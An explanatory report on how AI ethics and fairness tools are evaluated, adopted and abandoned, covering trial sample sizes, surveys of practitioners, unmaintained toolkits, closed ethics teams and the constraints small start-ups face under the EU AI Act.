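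Recorded harm can rise when an ethics tool works, because a team that starts looking for unfair results will probably find more of them and appear worse than a team that never checks. To compare the teams fairly, researchers would need to examine both teams' products in the same way, which requires access that companies may refuse.

Berman and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how to measure these tools' success, or even on what a control group should be. They recommend that toolmakers list the steps by which a tool is supposed to help and test as many as possible. For example, a datasheet works only if its author records the dataset's important features and a later user reads them before choosing the data. A trial could count how many users open the datasheet and how many then choose different data, without waiting to see whether a bad choice harms anyone.

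### How many teams a trial needs

A change in a product's design is a reasonable compromise between a list of possible harms, which is easy to count but may lead nowhere, and actual harm. Suppose that 30% of teams change a design for ethical reasons without a tool, and researchers want to know whether the tool raises this to 50%. They need enough teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's "power"). They also want no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. A standard approximation for the number of teams in each group is:

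n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

The trial therefore needs about 90 teams in each group, or 180 in total. The experiments described above studied individuals, and most were much smaller.

| Study | Participants | Main outcome |
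|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 168 in two groups | Stated intentions |
| *Farsight* | 42 in three groups | Harms listed |
| Nahar and colleagues | 29 in two groups | Time spent and kinds of harm listed |
| *PerspectiveCoach* | 18 | Reported reflection and conversation |
| Cowgill and colleagues | About 400 in four main groups | Errors and bias in finished programs |

A small sample can be enough when the effect is large and the outcome is a quantity, such as the number of harms listed, but it is much less useful for a yes-or-no outcome. With 14 teams per group, matching the 14 people per tool in the Farsight study, researchers would have at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in "yes" outcomes from 30% to 50%. The tool would have to raise the rate to nearly 80% for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

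Even 180 teams might be too few. Teams in the same department share managers and talk to each other, so researchers may have to assign whole departments to use the tool or not. If each department has ten teams whose results are slightly correlated (0.1), the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 171 teams per group. Very few companies have that many teams building AI products, so several would probably have to cooperate.

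A test that counted serious harms would need a far larger sample. If 2% of systems caused a serious harm within a year and a tool cut this to 1%, the same formula gives about 2,300 systems per group.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a change, since rewording a warning is not the same as removing a penalty for career gaps. The people judging the changes should not know which teams used the tool. The teams that don't use it should spend a similar amount of time on something else, such as a general quality review, because any meeting might lead someone to mention a problem.

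A large company that already plans to introduce a tool could do much of this testing cheaply. If it can't train every team at once, it could choose at random which teams start first, then compare them with those still waiting. The trial could be useful even if the tool changes partway through, as software often does. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run useful trials in schools despite changing policies, pupils who switch classes and teacher strikes.

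### False assurance

Trials should also check whether a tool makes decisions worse, because completing a form may make people less careful. At a hypothetical firm, managers test half of all models themselves and always find any fault. The firm then adopts a checklist that catches 20% of faulty models. Managers feel reassured and now test only a fifth of the models that pass, so they catch a fifth of the remaining 80% of faulty models, or 16%. The total caught falls from 50% to 36%. Researchers who counted only the faults caught by the checklist would wrongly conclude that it had helped.

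Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor the experiments in the table tested the warning about false assurance. Other studies provide only suggestive evidence. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a fairness assessment tool, three of five participants looked first at the overall score and examined particular measures only if it was low. A good overall score could therefore hide a bad result for one group. The study proposes a home page that displays the lowest fairness results, which might prevent this.

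Kaur and colleagues' experiment with explanation software comes closer to testing whether ethics tools change decisions, but it studied people misunderstanding charts, which is different from people becoming less careful because a colleague has completed a form.

Researchers could test the effect of documentation directly by giving managers the same faulty model and asking whether they would release it. Some managers would receive no documentation, some a careful assessment that mentioned the fault, and some an assessment full of vague answers. If managers with the vague assessment approved the model more often than those with no documentation, the mere existence of the form would be reassuring them. This experiment would be much easier to run than a trial with 180 working teams, because the researchers could plant the fault themselves and would know which managers had missed it.

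## How widely the tools are used, and when they are dropped

Experiments with ethics tools usually last an hour or two, so they can't show how many teams adopt a tool at work or how long they keep using it. Companies could measure this, but when Berman and colleagues tried to pick widely adopted tools for their study, they found that companies don't publish figures such as monthly user numbers. Researchers have to estimate use from interviews, surveys and software records, which give conflicting results.

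### A rising trend in 161 studies

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people building AI in companies. The two earliest date from 2019, and 49 appeared in 2024. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 interviewees per study. Twenty-eight studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two were controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly summarises what practitioners told researchers.

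Deng and colleagues describe a marked change between the earlier studies and those published since 2023.

| Activity | Earlier studies | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for fairness | A few committed individuals, often after a public complaint; some found bias "by happenstance" | Established procedures in some companies, sometimes starting before anyone builds a model |
| Explaining models | Improvised by team members | Formal requirements in some companies; practitioners adapt SHAP and LIME for their audiences |
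| Documentation | Often missing and rarely rewarded | Designated staff; part of some people's performance targets |
| Toolkits and checklists | Many practitioners had never heard of them | Regular use, with changes to suit the team's own work |

Later studies also include people whose whole job is responsible AI, among them engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some companies have made their internal guidelines compulsory and set up committees to oversee them.

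More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams were understaffed, and engineers who could have tested for fairness were assigned to build models. Some practitioners avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources.

The complaint remained common after 2022. Even if all 54 papers published before 2023 made it, at least 67 of the 107 later papers must have made it too. Both findings can be true, since a company can adopt a checklist without giving anyone time to act on the answers.

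### Who took part in the studies

The trend could look steeper than it is if researchers recruited different kinds of people over time. Many early studies introduced practitioners to a new tool and asked for their opinions, so they would naturally find that participants were unfamiliar with it. In the 2022 study of fairness toolkits, for instance, none of the 11 participants had used one before.

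Some of the later studies lean towards people who are likely to use the tools. For example, one that Deng and colleagues cite as evidence of established fairness testing involved practitioners who specialised in fairness. An example with invented figures shows the possible effect. If one practitioner in ten is an ethics specialist, and 80% of specialists and 15% of everyone else use ethics tools, a representative sample would put use at 21.5%. A sample in which six in ten people are specialists would put it at 54%, purely because of who was sampled.

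The evidence on customised checklists is also weaker than it appears. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues in which only three of the 13 participants had used the fairness checklist before, and much of the adapting happened during the research sessions.

The best evidence of a real change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in their field had come to see AI ethics as more important, and a difference in who was interviewed can't explain this. However, they were describing attitudes, and a field can take ethics more seriously without using more tools. They were also three years further into their careers, and the first interview may have made them more alert to the subject.

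The studies also cover a small part of the world. Deng and colleagues report in one place that about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, but in another that 38% recruited there. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. One study that compared Chinese and American practitioners found the Chinese group more optimistic about the social effects of big data and less aware of responsible AI, so a trend among American companies may not hold elsewhere.

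Most of the research concerns systems that make predictions, such as loan and hiring models. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI, and they call for studies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A team that tests a credit model every month may have no comparable routine for a chatbot. The review also excludes work published after August 2025, and companies have since put generative systems to many more uses.

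Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they are partly judging their own work. They know the field well, and they give the persistent problems as much space as the progress.

Ethics tools have probably become more common in large Western companies, especially among people with specialised jobs. The interviews can't show how much more common, because the participants aren't a representative sample of the whole industry.

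### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people, but they often ask about something other than tools. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. They recruited participants through online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 411 who gave their location, 201 lived in North America, 118 in Europe, 43 in Africa and 16 in Asia.

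Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers generally knew more of the ethical principles than software testers and security staff, who were mainly familiar with data protection and privacy. This matters for ethics tools because a company may rely on its testers to find unfair results.

In their interview study, Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often mentioned EU regulation. In the survey, however, participants from the EU, the wider European Economic Area and the UK were less familiar than North Americans with most principles and government initiatives. The exceptions were data protection, the right to privacy and the AI Act. Practitioners may have learned from European law about the subjects it covers without becoming more aware of ethics in general.

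Baldwin and colleagues ran their survey once, so it can't confirm a rise over time. The sample was also not representative. Participants recruited through Prolific had to use AI tools at least weekly and work in software-related industries, but the site could not select people by job, so someone who used a chatbot at a software company could qualify without building AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI data, draws on a McKinsey survey that rates companies' responsible AI practices from 1 to 4. A company at level 2 is integrating basic practices into its work, and one at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place. The global average rose from 2 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

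An average of 2.3 could mean that almost every company is making moderate progress, with 70% at level 2 and the rest at level 3. It could also mean that a large group has barely started, with 40% at level 1, 15% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. An increase of 0.3 can also occur because a different mix of companies answered the survey.

Another survey, by PwC (2025), had more positive results. It asked 310 American business leaders to place their organisations on a four-stage scale. 33% chose the "embedded" stage and 28% the "strategic" stage, so 61% said that responsible AI was actively integrated into their core operations and decisions. Another 21% were still developing training and governance, and 18% were at an earlier stage.

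The two surveys used different scales and covered different countries, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both rely on companies' descriptions of themselves and come from consultancies that sell advice on AI. A business leader may know that a programme exists without knowing how staff use it. At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, for example, a leader could have truthfully described a full programme even though data scientists did the minimum.

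Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) tried to make such ratings more precise in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. They surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions, and separated organisation-wide measures from those that staff apply to particular systems. They cite an earlier report in which 52% of companies did some responsible AI work, mostly on a limited scale. A company where only one team does such work would count the same in that figure as a company that reviews every product.

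None of these surveys reliably counts how many teams use a particular kind of tool. Stanford HAI says that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist either.

### Tools with no sign of use

An ethics tool can go unused or lose support in several ways. Practitioners may never adopt it, or a team may try it and stop. Its makers may stop maintaining the software, or a company may close the team that ran a procedure while leaving the procedure in place. Each leaves different traces, and researchers have measured only some of them.

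Berman and colleagues found no signs of use for seven of the 27 tools in their study. They accepted indirect evidence of use, and a tool could qualify in more than one way.

| Sign of use | Tools, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| More than 20 citations in research papers | 13 |
| More than 40 copies ("forks") made by users of GitHub | 8 |
| Inclusion in a larger software platform | 8 |
| Reported adoption by industry | 8 |
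| Continuing research | 2 |

This test is lenient, because researchers can cite a tool more than 20 times without any practitioner opening it, and programmers sometimes copy code that they never run. Berman and colleagues had also tried to choose widely adopted tools, so the share with no sign of use might be higher among the 243 they started with. But a company may use a workshop guide for years without telling anyone. Seven of the 27 tools had no public trace of use, but the number that nobody uses could be higher or lower.

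Documentation is easier to count than checklist use because people often publish it next to the model, as they do on Hugging Face. Outsiders have no similar way to count teams that worked through a checklist in a private meeting.

### Tools that teams try and drop

No study has followed a large group of teams after they adopted an ethics tool to see how many still used it a year or two later. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from seven teams that planned fairness tests with Madaio, Egede and colleagues. The teams let the work lapse between workshops, but researchers had brought the process to them, and they may never have intended to adopt it.

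A team that drops a tool may have found a better one, or it may have given up on the work. Software records contain a few clearer cases. Oracle's fairness software used to rely on measures from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. In April 2024, Oracle replaced some of them with its own versions because they ran faster, according to Oracle's *Release Notes* (2025). Oracle continued to measure fairness and later added a test for whether a language model is more toxic about some groups than others.

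Surveys of current use can miss a high dropout rate. Suppose 100 teams adopt a checklist each year, and half of the teams using it at the end of one year drop it during the next. The checklist would have 100 users at the end of the first year, 150 after the second and 175 after the third. A yearly survey would show use growing, although 125 of the 300 teams that adopted the checklist had dropped it.

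A company could learn more by recording when each team starts using a tool, then checking whether the team still uses it after six months, a year and two years. It should ask teams that stopped why they did, since a team that found the checklist useless needs a different remedy from one that lost the only colleague who organised the meetings. It should also check whether the remaining teams do anything with the tool, because a team that copies last year's answers would otherwise count as a continuing user.

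### Software that is no longer maintained

Researchers know most about this form of abandonment because programmers do much of their work in public. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found about 60 free fairness tools on GitHub. The researchers trained a program on 1,003 projects that earlier researchers had labelled, then used it to sort the fairness tools by level of maintenance. It classed 32.2% as active, roughly meaning that someone had changed the code in the past six months, and 62.7% as inactive. The owners of the other 5.1% had archived them, which makes the code read-only.

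More than half of the fairness projects (53%) became inactive within their first three years. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) also reports that only 20 of 62 projects were actively maintained, but it uses the same list of projects, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The first study's project count varies between passages, from 50 to 62, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

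Companies and other non-academic organisations ran the most stable projects. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. More contributors may help a project survive when one person leaves, but popular projects also attract contributors, so the cause could run in either direction. University projects made up 40% of the collection and tended to receive fewer and more irregular contributions. Nearly all academics have some reason to move on after publishing a paper about their software.

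Mim and colleagues did not compare these projects with other free software, so they can't show whether fairness tools become inactive unusually early. An inactive tool may still work. The formula for a selection rate will be the same in ten years, and a list of ethical questions needs few technical updates. But fairness software depends on other programs and may stop running when they change.

The records of five toolkits show how much their fates differ.

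| Tool | Latest known release or change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Version 0.14.0, June 2026 | Maintained |
| AI Fairness 360 | Version 0.6.1, April 2024 | No newer release by October 2026 |
| What-If Tool | Code changed in September 2024 | Version 1.8.1 still the latest release in November 2026 |
| Model Card Toolkit | Code changed in July 2023 | Archived in September 2024 |
| Responsibly | Version 0.1.3, April 2021 | No later changes listed |

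The two best-known fairness toolkits are *aif360* and Fairlearn. Neither piwheels, an archive of Python software, nor PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, listed a release of *aif360* after 8 April 2024. Over the same period, Fairlearn's volunteers and other contributors published four releases, according to piwheels. A practitioner who read a 2022 comparison of the two toolkits would have had little way of knowing that *aif360* would fall so far behind.

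Google's What-If Tool lets people change a model's inputs and see how its predictions are affected. PyPI's *witwidget* page still offers version 1.8.1 of the notebook edition. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change in September 2024, but it last checked that October and may have missed later changes. Responsibly is a smaller toolkit that measures and reduces bias. The last change listed in its *Revision History* (2021) mostly fixed problems with other software it depended on.

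Google handed Model Card Toolkit, which helps developers generate model cards, to a group of volunteers. The announcement, *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, said that the project now depended on "community contributions, bug fixes, and documentation". The volunteers planned to make it easier for newcomers to contribute. Ecosyste.ms shows no change to the code after July 2023, and the owner archived the project in 2024. The method has outlasted the toolkit, since model cards became customary on Hugging Face.

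Newer tools have also replaced some of the older ones. Mim and colleagues found that activity on projects for testing language models surged in 2023 and 2024. A company that switched to one of these because it now builds chatbots has not abandoned fairness testing. But a bank that still uses a conventional loan model may depend on a toolkit whose makers no longer fix its faults.

### What download counts show

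Downloads continue long after maintenance slows or stops. AI Fairness 360 had 8,384 downloads in a week about two years after its last release, according to Cloudsmith's *aif360* page. The number of users could be much smaller, because many companies run servers that reinstall a program's components whenever someone changes the code. A server that did this 20 times a day would download the toolkit 140 times a week, so about 60 such servers could account for the whole total. The count can also be too low, since a company may download a toolkit once and share its copy with hundreds of staff.

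Counts of other projects that depend on a tool have a similar weakness. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page listed 76 projects that used Model Card Toolkit. The first two were copies of the same collection of Google research code, so they did not reflect separate decisions to adopt the toolkit. The page also recorded 1,182 downloads in a month, about a year after the toolkit's last release.

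These figures still have some uses. A tool with no downloads almost certainly has no new users, and a sudden fall in downloads is a reason to ask what happened. Citations show that researchers are interested in a tool, and self-reports show that practitioners know about it or want to appear to. But finding out whether a team uses the tool on its products requires looking at the team's work.

### Procedures left without their teams

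A procedure can stay on a company's website after the people who ran it have gone. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and published a role-playing game called Judgment Call in which players imagine the harms a product could cause. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft cut it to around seven in a 2022 reorganisation and dismissed the remaining members in March 2023, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported at the time.

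Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and other staff working on the subject. In 2024 it said that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, though not all of them full-time. The closure therefore doesn't show that Microsoft gave up on AI ethics. But writing rules in a central office is a different job from working as a designer alongside a product team, and the total headcount doesn't show whether anyone took over the designers' work.

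Meta moved the members of its responsible AI team to other parts of the company in November 2023, most of them to generative AI, according to the news site The Information. Moving specialists into product teams can bring them closer to decisions, which ethics staff often want, but it can also leave them reporting to managers responsible for launch dates. In the mass layoffs after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dismissed its machine-learning ethics team, which had published research on bias in Twitter's algorithms, and announced no replacement.

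These cases are well known because the companies are famous and former employees spoke to journalists. No one keeps a register of ethics teams, so we don't know how many have closed, or whether closures outnumber new teams. Deng and colleagues found more dedicated roles in recent studies, but the roles were often insecure. Interviews with current ethics staff will tend to miss companies that no longer have such staff.

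An outsider can't easily tell when a procedure no longer has a team running it, because the template, policy and email address may remain. At the invented hiring firm, product teams might keep submitting impact assessments to an inbox that nobody reads, and the number of completed forms would not fall. The firm's managers could check by submitting an assessment that describes a serious fault and seeing whether anyone replies.

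## Start-ups and other teams with few resources

A start-up has probably never had the staff to run an ethics procedure, so it rarely has an abandoned one. The same is true of many city governments, clinics and property firms that build or buy AI systems. *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Crockett, Colyer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a World Bank estimate that small and medium-sized companies make up 90% of the world's businesses. (The European Union defines these as firms with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.) Yet most research on AI ethics in practice comes from large technology companies.

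### What small teams lack

Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people from start-ups, non-technology companies, a city government and an investment firm for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Nearly every organisation worried about releasing a biased model, and one interviewee called this the "biggest business concern" for companies adopting machine learning. But none of the interviewees described an effective way to evaluate fairness.

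A lack of money directly affected the models. One start-up that analysed videos of dogs retrained its model whenever it collected more data, but the new version sometimes performed unexpectedly worse. Large companies often train several versions and release the best, but this start-up could afford only one. It therefore put off adding more varied data until its users' needs forced it to. Hopkins and Booth warn that such caution can prolong a released model's biases. A shopping start-up recommended only a few familiar brands because cleaning up data from more brands would have cost too much.

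Small firms also have few users, so they may not have enough data to detect unfair results. Suppose a hiring product has handled only six applicants with long career gaps. If it shortlists such people 20% of the time, the chance that it shortlists none of the six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the firm could learn little from seeing none shortlisted. With 60 such applicants, a result of zero would be almost impossible at that rate, and the firm would know that something was wrong.

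Many interviewees struggled to hire specialists, and one found outside help too expensive. Several relied on their customers to catch the model's mistakes. A medical start-up considered its errors low-risk because the result would be a "$300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure", though a patient who had to pay the difference might not consider that low-risk. *SMEs and Explainable AI* (Wright, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Australian small firms and start-ups, likewise argues that such firms have less time than larger ones to learn what ethical principles require.

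Organisations outside the technology industry had some of the same problems, but they did not always do worse. The city's analytics office wanted a better way to assess fairness, and its models were mostly quick prototypes, but it was the only organisation that described a deliberate effort to record what its staff had learned about their data. It also involved people outside the team in planning what data to collect. A property start-up decided after a lot of preliminary work that people should continue to appraise homes. Its reasons were partly commercial, but even the poorest team can decide not to automate something.

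### Building on other companies' models

Many start-ups build on open-source models or on models from established companies, according to *Startups and AI policy*, a guide by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups. This saves them the cost of training a model, but they may be unable to find out how the model works or what data went into it. One small property company told Hopkins and Booth that it had stopped using such models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Its suppliers had also introduced errors into the company's data by changing their software without documenting the changes.

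Doing without a large company's model can be just as hard. Two language-learning start-ups found that users expected translations at least as good as Google's. The start-ups could not afford to pay for Google's system or to match it, so both limited what their products did.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a newer study, surveyed and interviewed product managers about their use of generative AI. It did not focus on small firms, but it suggests what people do when they can't change the model itself. About 80% had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. Some 43% had taken training, 38% had asked about a model or its data to understand the limitations, and 31% had used documentation or something similar to make systems more transparent. Interviewees also described simpler habits, such as checking a model's answers against their own judgement and keeping private data out of it.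 These habits can catch an obvious mistake or prevent a leak, but they are much less likely to reveal that a model scores one group of people slightly lower across thousands of decisions.

### Pressure to look impressive

Start-ups depend for their survival on investors and customers, who may reward the wrong things. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. The entrepreneurs said that they valued careful science but that many investors and customers lacked the knowledge to recognise it or were not interested in it.

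One entrepreneur felt obliged to report accuracy of at least 90%. If the model fell short, the company could switch from "top 3" accuracy, which counts the model as correct if the right answer is among its three best guesses, to "top 5". That would raise the figure without improving the model. "People just have artificial concepts of what's good and what's bad", the entrepreneur said. Another had used more varied data so that his model would work for more people, but it then looked worse than competitors' models that were given an easier test.

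Winecoff and Watkins describe this as decoupling, but here, by the entrepreneurs' own account, the work inside their companies was more careful than the marketing. That care did not always extend to ethics. A few entrepreneurs had designed their models to work equally well across demographic groups. Others thought race was irrelevant to their product, or that racial bias was a priority only in areas such as healthcare and finance.

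Some entrepreneurs resisted the pressure. One refused client requests that made the company uncomfortable and looked for investors who would accept the lost sales. Several used crowdfunding, which gave investors less control. But one entrepreneur acknowledged that being able to turn down money was "a luxury". Winecoff and Watkins point out that women and Black and Latino founders raise less money on average, so they are likely to have less choice.

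### What start-ups give up for their principles

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, studied how often start-ups give something up for their principles. They surveyed 225 AI start-ups in early 2021 and analysed up to 160 of them in detail. Of these, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles.

| What the start-up did because of its principles | Number | Share of the 93 with principles |
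|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Dropped training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the start-ups with principles had done at least one of these things, so their principles were not all for show. But the firms were describing their own conduct, and some might have made the same decisions without any principles. Only 6% of the companies the researchers contacted replied, and those that were proud of their conduct may have been more willing to reply.

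Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have AI ethics principles, and about 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The large companies may encourage their partners to behave well, or choose partners that already do. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version of the paper, adds that start-ups with principles were more likely to seek expert advice and more diverse training data.

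Ethical choices may not always hurt a company's prospects. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on a survey of 376 start-ups. Having an ethics policy was not related to later funding, but start-ups that had made sacrifices for ethical reasons, such as dropping data or turning down business, tended to raise more. Investors may regard a sacrifice as better evidence of quality than a policy, which any company can write. Another possible explanation is that start-ups with plenty of customers can more easily turn one down and would attract investors anyway.

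### Whether published toolkits suit small firms

Crockett and colleagues asked small British firms what kept them from using ethics toolkits. The researchers held two round-table discussions, which also included officials and politicians, and ran workshops for firms developing AI products. Participants lacked time, skills and training, and were unsure who would be liable if something went wrong. They found official guidance long and complicated, and one data scientist "did not know some of this existed". Many did not know how to involve the public or what they would gain by doing so. Participants liked consequence scanning, an exercise in thinking through a product's possible harms at the idea stage, but whether they would use it depended on having enough staff.

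The researchers then scored 77 toolkits on 33 criteria. No toolkit met them all, and the lowest scores were generally for practical use, which included worked examples and training. The top-ranked toolkit, from Microsoft, had neither. The British government's Data Ethics Framework, which is for public bodies, came second. It also lacked practical examples and specific training, so a small council might find it nearly as hard to use as a start-up would. These scores are experts' judgements of the documents, and Crockett and colleagues did not observe small firms trying all 77.

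In *No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks*, Qiang, Rhim and Moon (2023) tried four toolkits on software that a Canadian start-up with about 25 employees was developing to help doctors choose treatments for depression. The researchers acted as outside auditors. One of them, who had little technical background, applied each toolkit with guidance from a colleague.

| Toolkit | Maker | Format | Researcher's time |
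|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Canadian government | Online questionnaire | 1.5 hours |
| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | San Francisco's local government | Worksheet that rates risks | 4 hours |
| Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group | Checklist of 60 questions | 9 hours |
| Foresight into AI Ethics | Open Roboethics Institute, a non-profit | Guided process with interviews | 20 hours |

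The two questionnaire-style toolkits were quicker, but they oversimplified some issues. One included a question about whether the company had made sure that the system's social impacts were "well understood", which seemed to call for a yes or no. The other two toolkits led the researchers to ask how and why a problem might arise, and to consult more people.

Two of the start-up's senior staff then discussed the reports with the researchers for an hour. The staff said the findings reflected some of their own earlier discussions. They preferred specific results to vague warnings. They thought the open-ended toolkits would be most useful early in a project, with checklists to monitor progress later. They also saw a completed assessment as a "report card" to show outsiders.

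The European guidelines recommended explanations that all users could understand, but this conflicted with the company's medical judgement. The company feared that patients who saw the software's full list of treatments might reject their doctor's choice and obtain a different drug illegally. A general toolkit could not resolve this conflict, and the staff said they had to put clear legal requirements ahead of uncertain ethical ones.

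The start-up had already spent hours discussing ethics and published a report on it, so the toolkits might have revealed more at a company that had considered ethics less. The researchers did not examine the software's data or algorithm, or measure whether the product changed. They also interviewed healthy members of the public instead of patients with depression, who might have raised different concerns.

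### A time budget for five people

Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) write that the cost of AI ethics to software companies is still unclear. An invented example can show why the same tools burden a small team more than a large one. Five people are building software that ranks job applicants, using a language model rented from a larger company. They plan to release it in six weeks. At 40 hours a week each, they have 5 × 40 × 6 = 1,200 working hours.

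A team of five could use a full set of ethics tools, or hold a two-hour group session and spend ten hours following it up. The session takes ten hours of working time because all five attend.

| Task (all figures invented) | Full set | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Group discussion of possible harms | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Fairness tests, including finding data | 60 hours | 8 hours |
| Interviews with people the system affects | 40 hours | None |
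| Model card and datasheet | 30 hours | 2 hours, for a one-page record |
| Impact assessment | 25 hours | None |
| Outside review and replies | 15 hours | None |
| **Total** | **180 hours** | **20 hours** |
| **Share of 1,200 hours** | **15%** | **1.7%** |

The full set would take 180 hours, or three-quarters of one person's time for the whole release. For 200 people working on the same release, who have 48,000 hours between them, it would take only 0.4% of their time. The large company's advantage is smaller if its 200 people are working on 20 separate products, because each product would then need its own 180 hours and the share would rise to 7.5%.

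The four toolkits in the Canadian study took 34.5 hours altogether, about 3% of the small team's time. But that figure excludes the time the start-up's staff spent in interviews, and the researchers did not test the model or fix anything.

The short version can still find a serious problem. Suppose someone at the session asks about career gaps. The team takes 100 old applications, adds an 18-month gap to a copy of each, and compares each copy's score with the original's. This takes about a day and doesn't require access to the rented model's internals. Comparing matched pairs also avoids the problem of small numbers. If the copies consistently score lower, the team has found a penalty for career gaps. It can repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

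However, the team will run the test only if somebody thinks of career gaps. Five people in their twenties may not, but a mother returning to work might mention them within minutes of being interviewed. The short version also leaves out the outside reviewer who could challenge the founders' assumptions, and the documents that would warn an employer about the software's limits. Eight hours of testing will probably cover only one or two suspicions, and neither budget includes time to fix faults.

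The short session therefore works best at the start of a project, when it can help the team decide whether it needs the longer tools. A team building a playlist generator could reasonably stop there, but the team with the hiring software should go on to the longer tools, because five people can sell a product to hundreds of employers and affect as many applicants as a large company does.

### Changing course early

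In large companies, ethics staff often find a problem but lack the authority to fix it. Hopkins and Booth found that individuals in smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions. In the five-person start-up, the engineer who finds the career-gap penalty can tell the founder directly, and they can change the software the same day. When using an ethics tool, a small team will probably find it harder than a large company to notice a problem, but should find it easier to raise the problem and change the decision.

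Winecoff and Watkins argue that start-ups may be an ideal place to introduce ethical practices, because founders usually influence their companies even after they leave. For example, a start-up that decides early not to collect certain data never has to rebuild its product to work without that data.

But founders who can change course may not do so. Some of the entrepreneurs hoped to build their ethical values into the product later and had made little progress. A founder who wants to ignore a problem may have nobody above them to object, and a company that depends on one large customer can't easily refuse its requests. A change of course can also make a company less useful to society. One health start-up gave up AI products that an entrepreneur there thought could save lives, partly because approval from the US Food and Drug Administration was expensive and hard to get. It moved to a business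 she considered more profitable but less valuable.

### Help for small firms under the AI Act

Regulation can burden small firms more because they have fewer people and sales over which to spread the cost. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, bases this argument on experience at PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up. It warns that complex rules could help large companies monopolise AI.

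The European Union's AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, includes some relief for small firms. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. Governments must offer small firms training and answer their questions, and the European Commission has opened a help desk and an online tool for checking which rules apply.

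The Act also allows small firms to submit simpler technical documentation and sets a lower limit on their fines. A large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

This relief makes compliance easier, but a small firm with high-risk hiring software must still meet the Act's main requirements. It must first work out which duties apply. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out that these depend on whether a company develops, buys or merely uses an AI system, and that small firms often have no legal department to ask.

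Developers now offer cheap software to answer such questions. *TESSA* (2026) presents a chatbot that guides small firms through the Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines how well existing tools cover the law's requirements, and warns that unreliable ones could put privacy and security at risk. An error at the first step would be especially harmful, because if a checker wrongly tells the five-person team that its hiring software is not high-risk, the team may skip every later duty in good faith.

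### Certificates for large customers

Small firms often face demands from customers before any regulator contacts them. A large company or government may refuse to buy software from a start-up that can't show it meets certain standards. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that such proof can decide whether a firm wins a contract. These demands can give an engineer a good argument for spending time on safety, but answering them can use up that time. If ten customers each send a questionnaire that takes six hours, the five-person team will spend 60 hours on them, three times what it set aside for the short version of the ethics tools.

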